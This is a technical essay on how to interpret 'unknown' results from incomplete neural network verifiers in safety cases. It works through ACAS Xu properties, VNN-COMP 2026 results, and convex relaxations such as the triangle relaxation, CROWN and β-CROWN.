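# What "unknown" results from incomplete neural network verifiers should mean in a safety case

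## What a verifier can answer and what a safety case asks of it

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove mathematically that a network behaves as required on every input in some region, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tries. It gives one of three answers. "Verified" means it found a proof, "falsified" means it found an input on which the network breaks the requirement, and "unknown" means it found neither. Unknown answers are common, and anyone using a verifier's results to argue that a system is safe has to decide how to weigh those answers.

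### One query and its three possible answers

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its advice was originally stored in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which was worryingly large for certified avionics hardware, so engineers explored neural networks as a smaller substitute. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype of 45 networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

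One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked, φ3, requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. It covers states in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, its heading is almost exactly opposite to the aircraft's, and the speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second. In these states, the two aircraft are less than a second from meeting.

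A *query* is one question of this kind, made of a network, an input region and a property. The field's annual competition adds a time limit and calls the combination an "instance" in its rules (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The region here is a box in five dimensions, one for each input.

Verifiers turn the property into a *margin*, a number that follows from the network's output and is zero or more exactly when the property holds at that input. For φ3 a suitable margin at a flight state *x* is

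*m*(*x*) = score of "clear of conflict" − lowest of the four turn scores.

When the margin is positive, some turn beats "clear of conflict" (a tie also counts as safe here). A *counterexample* is an input in the region with a negative margin. The property holds if the lowest margin anywhere in the box, written *m\**, is at least zero. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022) set up the general problem in the same way in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, minimising over the input region and comparing the result with a safety threshold.

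The 2017 results include all three answers. Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, proved φ3 on all 42 networks they tested it on, in just under eight hours of total computing time. It falsified φ2 on 35 networks. It timed out on φ7, which covers nearly every possible encounter and forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large.

The φ2 result also shows that a "falsified" verdict does not by itself establish that a network is unsafe. The property says that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. The networks broke it because they are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, and the researchers accepted that behaviour on reflection. A counterexample shows that the network breaks the property as written, but engineers have to judge whether the behaviour is dangerous.

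### How a verifier arrives at its answer

A verifier is *sound* if it never returns "verified" when the property is false. It is *complete* if it would settle every query given unlimited time. Reluplex is complete in principle, because it can split the network's behaviour into cases until each is simple enough to solve exactly. An *incomplete* verifier can fail to verify a true property however long it runs, because it approximates what the network computes. Brown and colleagues describe the resulting caution as a trade-off for making the problem solvable in reasonable time.

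Most tools try the cheap things first. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal program that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered in the 2026 competition as a baseline, follows the usual order with nothing added:

1. It runs an *attack*, a search for a counterexample. The search starts at points in the region and moves step by step in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, without leaving the region. If it reaches a negative margin, the answer is "falsified".
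2. If the attack fails, the tool computes a *proved bound*, a number that the true margin can never fall below. It gets this from a *convex relaxation*, a larger and simpler convex set that contains everything the network can compute on the region. If the bound is zero or more, the answer is "verified".
3. If the bound is negative, the tool computes a tighter one by adjusting the relaxation. If that is negative too, the answer is "unknown".

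If *L* is the proved bound and *U* is the lowest margin the attack found, then *L* ≤ *m\** ≤ *U*, and the answer is "unknown" whenever *L* is negative and *U* is not. For example, if the attack gets the margin down to 0.1 and the bound is −0.3, the true worst margin lies between the two, but the run doesn't show whether it is below zero. If the property is true, the proof failed because of the *relaxation gap*, the distance from *L* up to *m\**, and a tighter relaxation could prove the property. If the property is false, the attack was too weak to find a counterexample, and no relaxation can produce a proof, however tight it is.

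Both cases occur in the ACAS Xu results that Ladner and colleagues published. Their list numbers the queries without naming the properties, but the order and outcomes identify them. On φ3 for the first of the 45 networks, SuperSimple's entry is blank, and six other tools proved the property in 2 to 13 seconds. Its entry is also blank on φ7, which Reluplex could not settle in 2017, but the property is false, and six tools found a counterexample in under 8 seconds each.

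### One label, several causes

The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Any other result, which the rules list as "Timeout / Runtime Error / Unknown", scores zero. This is a sensible way to rank tools, but it groups at least five different events together.

In the case just described, the relaxation is too loose. The method has finished, and running it again will give the same bound, so a better result requires a tighter relaxation or a smaller region.

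A *timeout* means that the method reached its time limit with steps still left to run. People choose that limit. For ACAS Xu in 2026, the organisers set it at 116 seconds per query so that the whole set would fit into six hours. Some of these verdicts would change with a different time limit or a faster machine.

Whether a query runs out of memory also depends on the machine. Most teams in 2026 chose a computer with a 24 GB GPU, and a query that runs out of memory there may finish on a GPU with more memory, or if the verifier loads less work at a time.

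A verifier cannot begin its analysis if the network contains an operation it doesn't support. Agate, an early-stage entry, could not process networks that select parts of their data while running, or properties with strict inequalities. SobolBox, which looks for counterexamples by sampling, answers "unknown" for any network with more than 21,201 effective input dimensions because its sampling sequence is limited to that number.

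A crash, finally, is a fault in the tool or its installation.

How much an analyst learns from an "unknown" result, and how to respond to it, depend on its cause. If the bound was too loose, the analyst still has its numerical value and usually a failed attack, which provide some information about the network. After a crash or an unsupported operation, the analyst may know no more about the network than before. More computing time is the obvious response to a timeout, but it does not help if the tool does not support an operation.

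### Why the third answer cannot be abolished

A complete verifier would eventually answer every query, but it can take too long in practice. Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether any input violates a property is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody has found a method that finds them quickly in every case.

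Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is a list of *n* clauses, each satisfied when at least one of three true-or-false statements is true, and the question is whether some assignment satisfies all of them. Give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − *x* then negates a variable. For a clause with statements *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, the expression

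*y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *q*₃)

equals 1 if at least one statement is true and 0 if none is. Add up these values over all clauses, and the total reaches *n* exactly when the assignment solves the puzzle. Anyone who could always decide quickly whether the output can reach *n* could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

The last step of the construction is to exclude the values between 0 and 1, because inputs in a real query range over the whole interval. For this purpose, *Reluplex* requires max(0, ε − *x*) + max(0, *x* − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, but every *x* in the interval satisfies this constraint. The theorem still holds if the construction instead requires *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1) to equal zero for each input, because that expression is zero only at 0 and 1.

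Finding a violation is thus NP-complete, and proving that there is none is coNP-hard. A counterexample is short, and anyone can check it by running the network once, but nobody knows how to give every true property a proof of manageable length. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no sound and complete verifier can be fast on every query. A tool with a time limit will therefore sometimes reach it before settling the query, and must still return some result.

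The theorem is about the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. With 300 ReLU units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, yet Reluplex needed only 52,080 splits to prove φ3 on 42 networks. By 2026 three tools could settle all 186 ACAS Xu queries in the competition. Larger networks are still difficult. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, on 60,000 queries about six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, with 1,000 seconds for each query. The tool timed out on 2,994 queries, about 5 percent overall and 14 percent on one network. In the main track of the competition it settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries.

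### What a safety case needs

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the top-level claim that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two narrower claims support it: the system would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks, and it poses no risk of novel ones. Arguments link each claim to the ones below, and evidence supports the claims at the bottom. A *defeater* is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. Developers can seldom be certain of such claims, so whoever decides on deployment will also ask how much confidence the claims deserve.

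A safety case for ACAS Xu might include the claim that the system never advises "clear of conflict" when a collision is imminent. This claim covers every flight state that the aircraft could meet, but a verifier only gives answers about separate boxes of states. The box for φ3 takes up about one forty-millionth of the volume that φ7 covers. Volume is a poor measure of importance, since a head-on encounter at close range matters far more than its share of the space, but the figure gives an idea of how small a region one answer can cover. The gap is even larger for image classifiers, because a typical query covers one photograph and slight changes to it, while the domain is everything that the camera might see.

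Even if every answer on the list were "verified", the safety case would therefore still need an argument about the states between the boxes. Unknown verdicts add gaps inside the boxes, where the verifier was run but did not settle the question. Testing alone cannot fill these gaps. Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz and colleagues point out that even this cannot prove the absence of faults in a network whose inputs vary continuously. Each gap is a defeater, because the network may give the forbidden advisory somewhere in that box and nobody has shown that it does not.

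### Three ways to read a hole

The cautious reading counts every unknown verdict as unsafe. Brown and colleagues describe incomplete verifiers this way, saying they "may conservatively suggest a network is unsafe when it is truly safe". If the verifier is sound, this reading never overstates safety on the queries asked, but it can badly understate it. SuperSimple settled 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries. Counting the other 94 as unsafe brings the total of unsafe queries to 132, while the true number is 47. A stronger tool would lower the count without any change to the networks.

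One could also ignore the unknown results and judge the network only on the settled queries. That judgment can be too favorable or too harsh, as SuperSimple's results on three of the competition's benchmarks show. In the table, safeNLP contains queries about small sentence classifiers, and SoundnessBench contains artificial queries, many with counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks.

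| Benchmark | Queries | Verified by SuperSimple | Falsified by SuperSimple | No answer | Unanswered queries that another tool falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 161 | 662 | 257 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 | 38 | 94 | 9 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 11 | 0 | 49 | 45 |

Ignoring the unknown results makes the ACAS Xu networks look worse than they are, because 41 percent of the settled queries are false, compared with 25 percent of all queries. Ignoring them on SoundnessBench makes the networks look perfect, although at least three quarters of the properties are false.

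The remaining option is to treat an unknown verdict as partial evidence, which should change the estimate of the danger by an amount that depends on how often the attack finds a counterexample that exists and how often the relaxation proves a property that is true. This can make a large difference. As the last two columns of the table show, among the queries that the same tool left unanswered, the share of false properties was zero on safeNLP, about 10 percent on ACAS Xu and 92 percent on SoundnessBench. Those shares are available only because stronger tools later settled nearly all of the queries. The hard cases for a safety argument are the *unresolved* queries, which still have neither a proof nor a counterexample after all the effort spent on them, so no such share is available for them.

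## How a relaxation produces an unknown verdict

A network with a single ReLU unit is enough to produce an unknown verdict on a true property. Take two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the network

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₂ + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂),

where ReLU(*a*) = max(0, *a*). It computes the larger of its two inputs. When *x*₁ is larger, the ReLU unit adds the difference to *x*₂, which gives *x*₁. When *x*₂ is larger, the unit adds nothing. The output therefore never exceeds 1.

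Let the property be "the output is at most 1.2". The margin is then 1.2 − *f*, and its lowest value *m\** is 0.2, so the property is true.

### Two proofs that fail

*Interval bound propagation*, the simplest method, replaces every quantity in the network with a range that contains all its possible values. The difference *a* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(*a*) lies between 0 and 1. Since *x*₂ also lies between 0 and 1, the output ReLU(*a*) + *x*₂ lies between 0 and 2. The proved lower bound on the margin is therefore 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, and the verdict is "unknown". The bound is loose because the method treats the two occurrences of *x*₂ as independent. The output could reach 2 only if *x*₂ were 0 inside the ReLU and 1 outside it, and no input has both values.

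The *triangle relaxation* keeps the expression *x*₁ − *x*₂ intact and approximates only the ReLU. For *a* between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU is a bent line that runs from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (1, 1). The smallest convex set containing that line is the triangle with those three corners. Its top edge gives the inequality ReLU(*a*) ≤ (*a* + 1)/2, and substituting this into the network gives

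*f* ≤ *x*₂ + (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5.

The result is better than 2 because part of *x*₂ now cancels. The proved bound on the margin rises to −0.3, which is still negative, so the verdict remains "unknown". The relaxation gap is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5.

Lowering the limit from 1.2 to 0.9 makes the property false. Every input with a coordinate above 0.9 violates it, which is 19 percent of the square. The triangle calculation doesn't involve the limit, so it still gives 1.5, and the verdict is still "unknown". The relaxation's failure alone therefore doesn't show whether a property is true or false. The size of the shortfall isn't a safe guide either. Intervals fell short by 0.8 on the true property, while the triangle falls short by only 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 on the false one.

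### What the failed proof leaves behind

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) states that "no conclusion can be drawn" when the proved bound is negative. This is correct about whether the property holds, but the run also produces a numerical bound and usually a point, and both are useful.

The triangle calculation proves that the output never exceeds 1.5, so if the network does break the limit of 1.2, it breaks it by at most 0.3. This bound is as well proved as any "verified" verdict, and a safety case can use it directly. How useful it is depends on what the output means. If the output is a steering angle and the mechanics tolerate anything up to 1.6, the bound of 1.5 rules out the danger even though the original query is unresolved. If the output is the difference between two class scores, a lower bound of −0.3 helps much less, because any negative margin changes the classification.

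A verifier that times out can still leave a usable bound, which is lost if the analyst records only "unknown". In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) stop their verifier early and take the lowest bound over all the pieces it has split the query into. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) designed solvers that have a valid bound after every iteration, so interrupting them gives a looser bound that is still sound.

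The relaxation reaches its worst value at the input (1, 1). There *a* is 0, so the real ReLU unit outputs 0, while the triangle allows anything up to 0.5. That difference accounts for the entire relaxation gap. Running the real network once on this input gives an output of 1. If the limit is 1.2, the output is within it, and the input is what *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on verifying compressed networks, calls a spurious counterexample. If the limit is 0.9, the same input is a real counterexample, and the verdict changes from "unknown" to "falsified".

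The property can be false even if the real network stays within the limit at the relaxation's worst point, because the real violations may be elsewhere. For example, if we subtract 0.2(*x*₁ + *x*₂) from the output of the example network and set the limit at 0.7, the relaxation's worst point is still (1, 1), where the relaxed output is 1.1 and the real output is 0.6. But the real output at (1, 0) is 0.8, so the property is false. The worst point is still a sensible place to start an attack. In this example, a gradient search from (1, 1) moves along an edge of the square to a corner where the real output is 0.8.

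### One split settles both queries

The triangle is loose only because the ReLU's input can be negative or positive. Splitting the square along the line *x*₁ = *x*₂ removes this uncertainty:

- Where *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the ReLU passes its input on unchanged. The output is *x*₂ + *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *x*₁, which is at most 1.
- Where *x*₁ < *x*₂, the ReLU outputs 0. The output is *x*₂, which is also at most 1.

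The output stays within the limit of 1.2 in both halves, so the original property is verified. With a limit of 0.9, the property is falsified, because the network is linear in each half, which makes the bound of 1 exact, and inputs such as (1, 0) reach it.

Branch and bound repeats this step on larger networks, one unit at a time, and each split can double the number of cases.

Rewriting the network cannot replace splitting. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved that no finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers lets the triangle relaxation find exact bounds on every input box. They found this surprising because the exact bounds are easy to find by other means. The maximum never decreases when an input increases, so its highest value on a box occurs where both inputs are largest.

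### Where the looseness comes from

The same construction works for any ReLU unit once the verifier has bounds *l* and *u* on the unit's input *z*. If *l* ≥ 0, the output is simply *z*, and if *u* ≤ 0, it is 0. Neither case requires any approximation. If *l* < 0 < *u*, the unit is *unstable*, and the triangle relaxation consists of three inequalities:

ReLU(*z*) ≥ 0,  ReLU(*z*) ≥ *z*,  ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

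With *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, the last of these is the line (*z* + 1)/2 from the example. The triangle is tallest at *z* = 0, where it allows an output of −*ul*/(*u* − *l*) although the true output is 0. Doubling both bounds doubles this error and quadruples the triangle's area, −*ul*/2. Other activation functions need other lines. For the S-shaped sigmoid, *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses a tangent on one side and a chord on the other if the curve bends in only one direction over the input range. If the range includes both bends, the chord crosses the curve and is no longer a sound bound.

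The errors of separate unstable units can add up. If an output is the sum of 100 copies of the example network, each with its own inputs, the true maximum is 100 and the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 150, so the gap grows from 0.5 to 50.

The bounds get looser with depth because *l* and *u* come from earlier layers, where the verifier has already approximated. Suppose we extend the example to three inputs by feeding the first result into a second copy of the network, which computes max(max(*x*₁, *x*₂), *x*₃). The relaxation allows the inner maximum to reach 1.5, so the second ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1.5 instead of from −1 to 1. This makes its triangle larger than necessary, and the bound on the final output is 1.9. Each further input raises the bound from *B* to *B* + 1/(*B* + 1), which gives about 2.24 for four inputs and 3.79 for ten. Intervals give 3, 4 and 10 for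 the same three networks. The true maximum is always 1, so "the output is at most 1.2" is true of every network, but the relaxation's bound rises further above 1.2 with each added input.

Interval bounds loosen with depth even in a purely linear network. For example, suppose each layer rotates points in the plane by 45 degrees. Intervals can describe only axis-aligned boxes, and the smallest such box around a square turned by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square. Eight of these layers return every point to its starting position, but the interval bounds are then 16 times too wide. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves exponential growth of this kind for layers that, like rotations, preserve distances.

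The number of unknown verdicts depends on how developers trained the network as well as on the verifier. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) shows that in purely linear networks with random starting weights, the tightness of interval bounds falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. Training a network against its own interval bounds makes them much tighter but reduces its accuracy.

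### Intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN

Solving the triangle relaxation exactly requires a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, and a large network requires many of them. CROWN takes less computation because it bounds each unstable ReLU with just one line above and one line below. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, and the lower line is α*z*, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

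CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. It writes the output as a linear expression in the last layer's units, replaces each unit with its upper or lower line depending on the sign of its coefficient, and repeats this for the layer before. The result is a linear function of the inputs, whose lowest value on a box is easy to compute. CROWN multiplies out linear layers before it takes any bound, so they cause no loss of precision, and it gets the exact answer on the eight rotations.

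The remaining choice is α, which CROWN sets by a rule of thumb, using whichever of the lines 0 and *z* is closer to the ReLU overall. That line can give a bound too loose to settle the query. Suppose the margin is ReLU(*z*) + 0.5 and *z* ranges from −1 to 2. More of the range is positive, so CROWN uses the line *z*, and its lower bound on the margin is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The verdict is "unknown", even though the margin is always at least 0.5 because a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

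α-CROWN, which Xu and colleagues introduced, treats the slopes as adjustable and improves them by following the gradient of the bound. In this case it moves α to 0 and proves the property. Every value of α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time.

| Method | How it treats an unstable ReLU | Upper bound on the maximum of two inputs (true value 1) | Lower bound on ReLU(*z*) + 0.5 (true value 0.5) |
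|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | A range of outputs | 2 | 0.5 |
| CROWN | Two lines, with the lower slope set by a rule | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| α-CROWN | Two lines, with the lower slope optimised | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear program | The whole triangle | 1.5 | 0.5 |

CROWN gives a looser bound than plain intervals in the last column, so a more elaborate method does not always give a better bound. In the other column, optimising α changes nothing because an upper bound on this network uses only the upper line, which is fixed.

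Xu and colleagues note that if *l* and *u* are held constant, the best choice of α gives the same bound as the linear program. α-CROWN can also give a tighter bound than that program, because it computes *l* and *u* with adjustable slopes too, and tightening them shrinks the triangles. They report that this is still one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program. However, it cannot give a tighter bound than solving the triangle relaxation exactly at every unit from the first layer onwards. In 2019, researchers did this calculation to find out how much the whole family of methods could improve.

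### The single-neuron barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) shows that a large group of verifiers, including CROWN, all relax each layer's activation function separately. For ReLU networks, none of them can produce a tighter bound than solving the triangle relaxation exactly. The paper also proves that the same limit applies to the dual problem, which searches over multipliers instead of the network's values. Later papers call this limit the *single-neuron barrier* because the relaxation treats each neuron separately.

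The theorem did not show whether the limit mattered in practice. If existing tools were far below it, better algorithms could still remove most unknown verdicts. Salman and colleagues therefore computed the limit. Working layer by layer, they solved one linear program for *l* and another for *u* at every unit, and then solved the final program for the margin. The experiments ran in parallel on a cluster with 1,000 CPU nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years.

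For comparison, they ran a quick verifier from the same family, a gradient-based attack, and an exact solver with a one-hour time limit. The table shows some of their results for handwritten-digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 units each. The perturbation size is the largest change allowed to any pixel. All figures are percentages of the test images. Images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation count as not robust.

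| Training and perturbation size | Shown not robust by attack | Shown not robust by exact solver | Not proved robust by exact solver | Not proved robust by exact triangle relaxation | Not proved robust by quick verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 0.03 | 20.37 | 20.43 | 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| On attacked images, 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25 | 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| Against relaxation bounds, 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
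| Against relaxation bounds, 0.3 | 57.29 | 59.85 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |

For the network trained on attacked images, the quick verifier and the attack together left 55 percent of the images undecided. Solving the relaxation exactly reduced this only to 46 percent. A second experiment measured the largest perturbation that each method could prove harmless on ten digit images and ten images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On the digits, the attack succeeded only with perturbations 1.5 to 5 times the proved limit, except on networks trained against relaxation bounds, where the ratio was below 1.5. On the photographs, the ratio was 1.5 to 2 for all networks.

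The exact solver helps to distinguish unknown verdicts caused by a loose relaxation from those caused by a weak attack. For the network trained on attacked images, it proved robustness for at least 27 of the 46 percentage points that the relaxation had left undecided. Most of these unknown verdicts therefore arose because the relaxation was too loose to prove a true property.

Among the networks trained against relaxation bounds, the share of unknown verdicts that fall on non-robust images varies widely. This share can be calculated from the table because the exact solver settled every image for these networks. For the network tested at a perturbation size of 0.1, the attack and the exact relaxation together left 3.85 percent of images undecided, and about a quarter of those were not robust. For the network tested at 0.3, which had the same architecture and type of training, they left 2.88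 percent undecided, and almost nine in ten of those were not robust.

Salman and colleagues pointed out that applications differ in how tight a bound they need, and that developers can train networks for which the relaxation is accurate. Their figures for such networks support this, although the error rates are high at large perturbation sizes. At a perturbation size of 0.3, the network misclassified 39 percent of the unperturbed test images.

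### How later tools got past it

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each activation function separately and bound the whole region at once, and later tools dropped one or both restrictions. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) still treats one ReLU at a time but relaxes it together with the weighted sum that feeds it. The best convex set for this combination can be much smaller than the triangle. In the paper's experiments, even a fast version of the method proved more than solving the triangle relaxation exactly.

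Splitting made a larger difference. CROWN can bound each half of a split query, but it cannot use the condition that defines the half, such as *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂. This did no harm in the two-input example, because *x*₁ and *x*₂ are at most 1 on the entire square. In deeper networks, several splits can contradict one another, and a verifier that ignores the conditions may spend time on cases that contain no inputs. Wang and colleagues' method, β-CROWN, attaches an adjustable multiplier β to each condition and optimises these multipliers along with the slopes, so the bounds take the conditions into account. It still runs efficiently on a GPU.

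The paper measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. On one digit classifier trained on attacked images, CROWN certified 1.0 percent of 200 images. A relaxation that considers several neurons jointly, and needs more computation, certified 44.5 percent, and β-CROWN with splitting certified 70.5 percent. Attacks showed that at most 76.5 percent could be certified. CROWN therefore left 75.5 percent of the images undecided, and at least 92 percent of those unknown verdicts were for properties that were true.

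The improvement varied by network. On a small convolutional digit classifier, β-CROWN reduced the undecided share from 57.4 percent to 0.5 percent. On a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on attacked images, it left 18.5 percent of images undecided, compared with 43.5 percent for CROWN.

α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, is built on the same methods. As its developers describe it in Ladner and colleagues' report, it optimises the slopes, splits the query and adds *cutting planes*, extra linear constraints that remove parts of the relaxation the network cannot reach. For smaller networks it can also hand the problem to an exact solver, which uses α-CROWN's values for *l* and *u*. A tool of this kind returns "unknown" only after much more work than a single pass of CROWN.

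## What stronger relaxations can and cannot settle

If a true property stays unknown under the triangle relaxation, a tighter relaxation may prove it. The triangle constrains one ReLU's input and output at a time. Tighter methods constrain more of the network's values together, which rules out more combinations of values that the network cannot produce but makes the problem larger. The table compares the main families of methods on the two-input network from the previous section, *x*₂ + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), whose true maximum output is 1.

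| Relaxation | What it constrains together | Cost | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Nothing | One pass through the network | 2 |
| Triangle | One ReLU's input and output | Three inequalities per unstable unit | 1.5 |
| Groups of neurons | Several unstable ReLUs in one layer | Rises steeply with group size | 1.5 |
| One neuron with its inputs | One ReLU and everything that feeds it | Up to exponentially many inequalities | 1 |
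| Whole layer | All units in a layer | Impractical for wide layers | 1 |
| Several layers | All units in consecutive layers | Higher still | 1 |
| Semidefinite | Products of any two quantities | A matrix with a row per quantity | 1.21 |
| Doubly non-negative | The same products, none negative | The same matrix, with a constraint on every entry | 1.07 |
| Completely positive | The same products, described exactly | NP-hard | 1 |
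| Sherali-Adams, level *m* | On/off states of all *m* unstable units | Up to 2ᵐ cases in one program | 1 |

The bound never loosens along two sequences of rows: from intervals to triangles, groups, whole layers and several layers, and from semidefinite to doubly non-negative to completely positive. There is no fixed order between the two sequences. The whole-layer relaxation gives a tighter bound than the doubly non-negative one here, but a looser bound in a later example.

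### One neuron with its inputs

The triangle gives 1.5 because it uses only the range of the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂. The separate ranges of *x*₁ and *x*₂ contain more information. Since *x*₂ is never negative, the difference is at most *x*₁, and since *x*₁ is at most 1, the difference is at most 1 − *x*₂. Neither limit is ever negative, so both also hold for the ReLU's output:

ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) ≤ min(*x*₁, 1 − *x*₂).

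Adding *x*₂ to the second limit gives *f* ≤ *x*₂ + 1 − *x*₂ = 1, which is exact. The top edge of the triangle is the average of the two limits, (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2, so the triangle enforces the average but not each limit separately.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derived all such inequalities for a ReLU with any number of inputs in a box. Together they describe the convex hull of the neuron's inputs and output, which is the smallest convex set containing every combination of values that can occur. The triangle relaxation can exceed this hull by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Describing the hull for a neuron with 20 inputs can take as many as 1,847,560 inequalities, but a program doesn't have to list them all. Given a point in the relaxation, it can find the most violated inequality in time proportional to the number of inputs, add it and solve again.

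De Palma and colleagues found that such a program can give a looser result than the triangle relaxation if it leaves out explicit bounds on the ReLU's input.

Grouping neurons helps in other cases. The network ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) always outputs 0, but using a separate triangle relaxation for each ReLU allows any output from −0.5 to 0.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Relaxing both units together preserves the fact that they are equal, so the only possible output is 0. Grouping unstable neurons makes no difference for the two-input maximum, which has only one unstable neuron.

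### A true property that no layer-by-layer relaxation can prove

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that these improvements cannot always give the exact answer, however large the group of neurons. The proof uses the tightest possible relaxation of one layer at a time, which takes the convex hull of all the layer's input-output pairs over the set it receives. No practical layer-by-layer method is tighter, so the limit applies to all of them.

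Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1, and the argument takes five steps.

1. The first layer computes *u*₁ = ReLU(−*x*₁ − 1.5*x*₂ − 0.5) and *u*₂ = ReLU(−*x*₁ + 1.5*x*₂ − 0.5).
2. The rest of the network computes |*u*₁ − 1| + |*u*₂ − 1|, using two ReLUs for each absolute value.
3. The pairs (*u*₁, *u*₂) that the first layer can produce form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two thin spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The output is at least 1 everywhere on this set.
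4. Any convex set that contains both tips also contains the point halfway between them, (1, 1). There the rest of the network would output 0.
5. Constraints on later layers cannot remove (1, 1), because each one links only neighbouring layers. The lower bound is therefore 0 or less, although the true minimum is 1.

The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) produce the two tips. The input midway between them produces (0.5, 0.5), and no input produces (1, 1). The property "the output is at least 0.5" therefore holds with a margin, but every layer-by-layer relaxation returns "unknown".

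Mao and colleagues then proved that the error can be arbitrarily large. For any input region bounded by flat faces and any number *T*, some network has a relaxation gap of at least *T*. Their construction multiplies the output by a large constant, which also scales the real outputs, so this result alone doesn't show that the gap can be large relative to the range of real outputs. A further theorem shows that the range the relaxation allows can also be any number of times wider than the real range.

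Relaxing several layers jointly does not remove the problem. In the example, relaxing the whole network jointly would give the exact answer, because it would connect the gap between the spikes with the absolute values that follow. For a relaxation that covers *r* consecutive layers at a time, the proof prevents this by inserting at least *r* layers that pass their input on unchanged. No group of *r* consecutive layers then includes layers from both sides of the padding, so the relaxation still allows (1, 1).

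The same trick works if the window grows with the network, as long as it covers a fixed fraction of the layers that is below 100 percent. For a window covering 90 percent, adding 55 padding layers to the five-layer example (the paper counts linear steps and ReLUs separately) gives 60 layers. Each window then covers 54 layers, which is too few to cross the padding. The paper extends the theorem to the sigmoid and tanh activation functions and formalises its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

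Nobody would deploy a network with 55 idle layers, and a verifier could delete them. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every network, but it does not establish how often trained networks cause the same difficulty.

### Splitting and rewriting

Splitting resolves the example quickly. Splitting the input square where the second unit switches on gives a lower bound of 1 on one side and 0.5 on the other, which proves "the output is at least 0.5". Another split, where the first unit switches on, raises the bound to 1 everywhere.

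The whole-layer relaxation is exact on a piece of the input region if the piece's image stays convex after every layer. Mao and colleagues show that cutting the region into such pieces always gives the exact answer. They also show that, in the worst case, this relaxation never needs more pieces than single-neuron methods that keep splitting until every unit is stable, and it can need far fewer. For the maximum of ten inputs, it needs one piece, while the single-neuron methods need 512.

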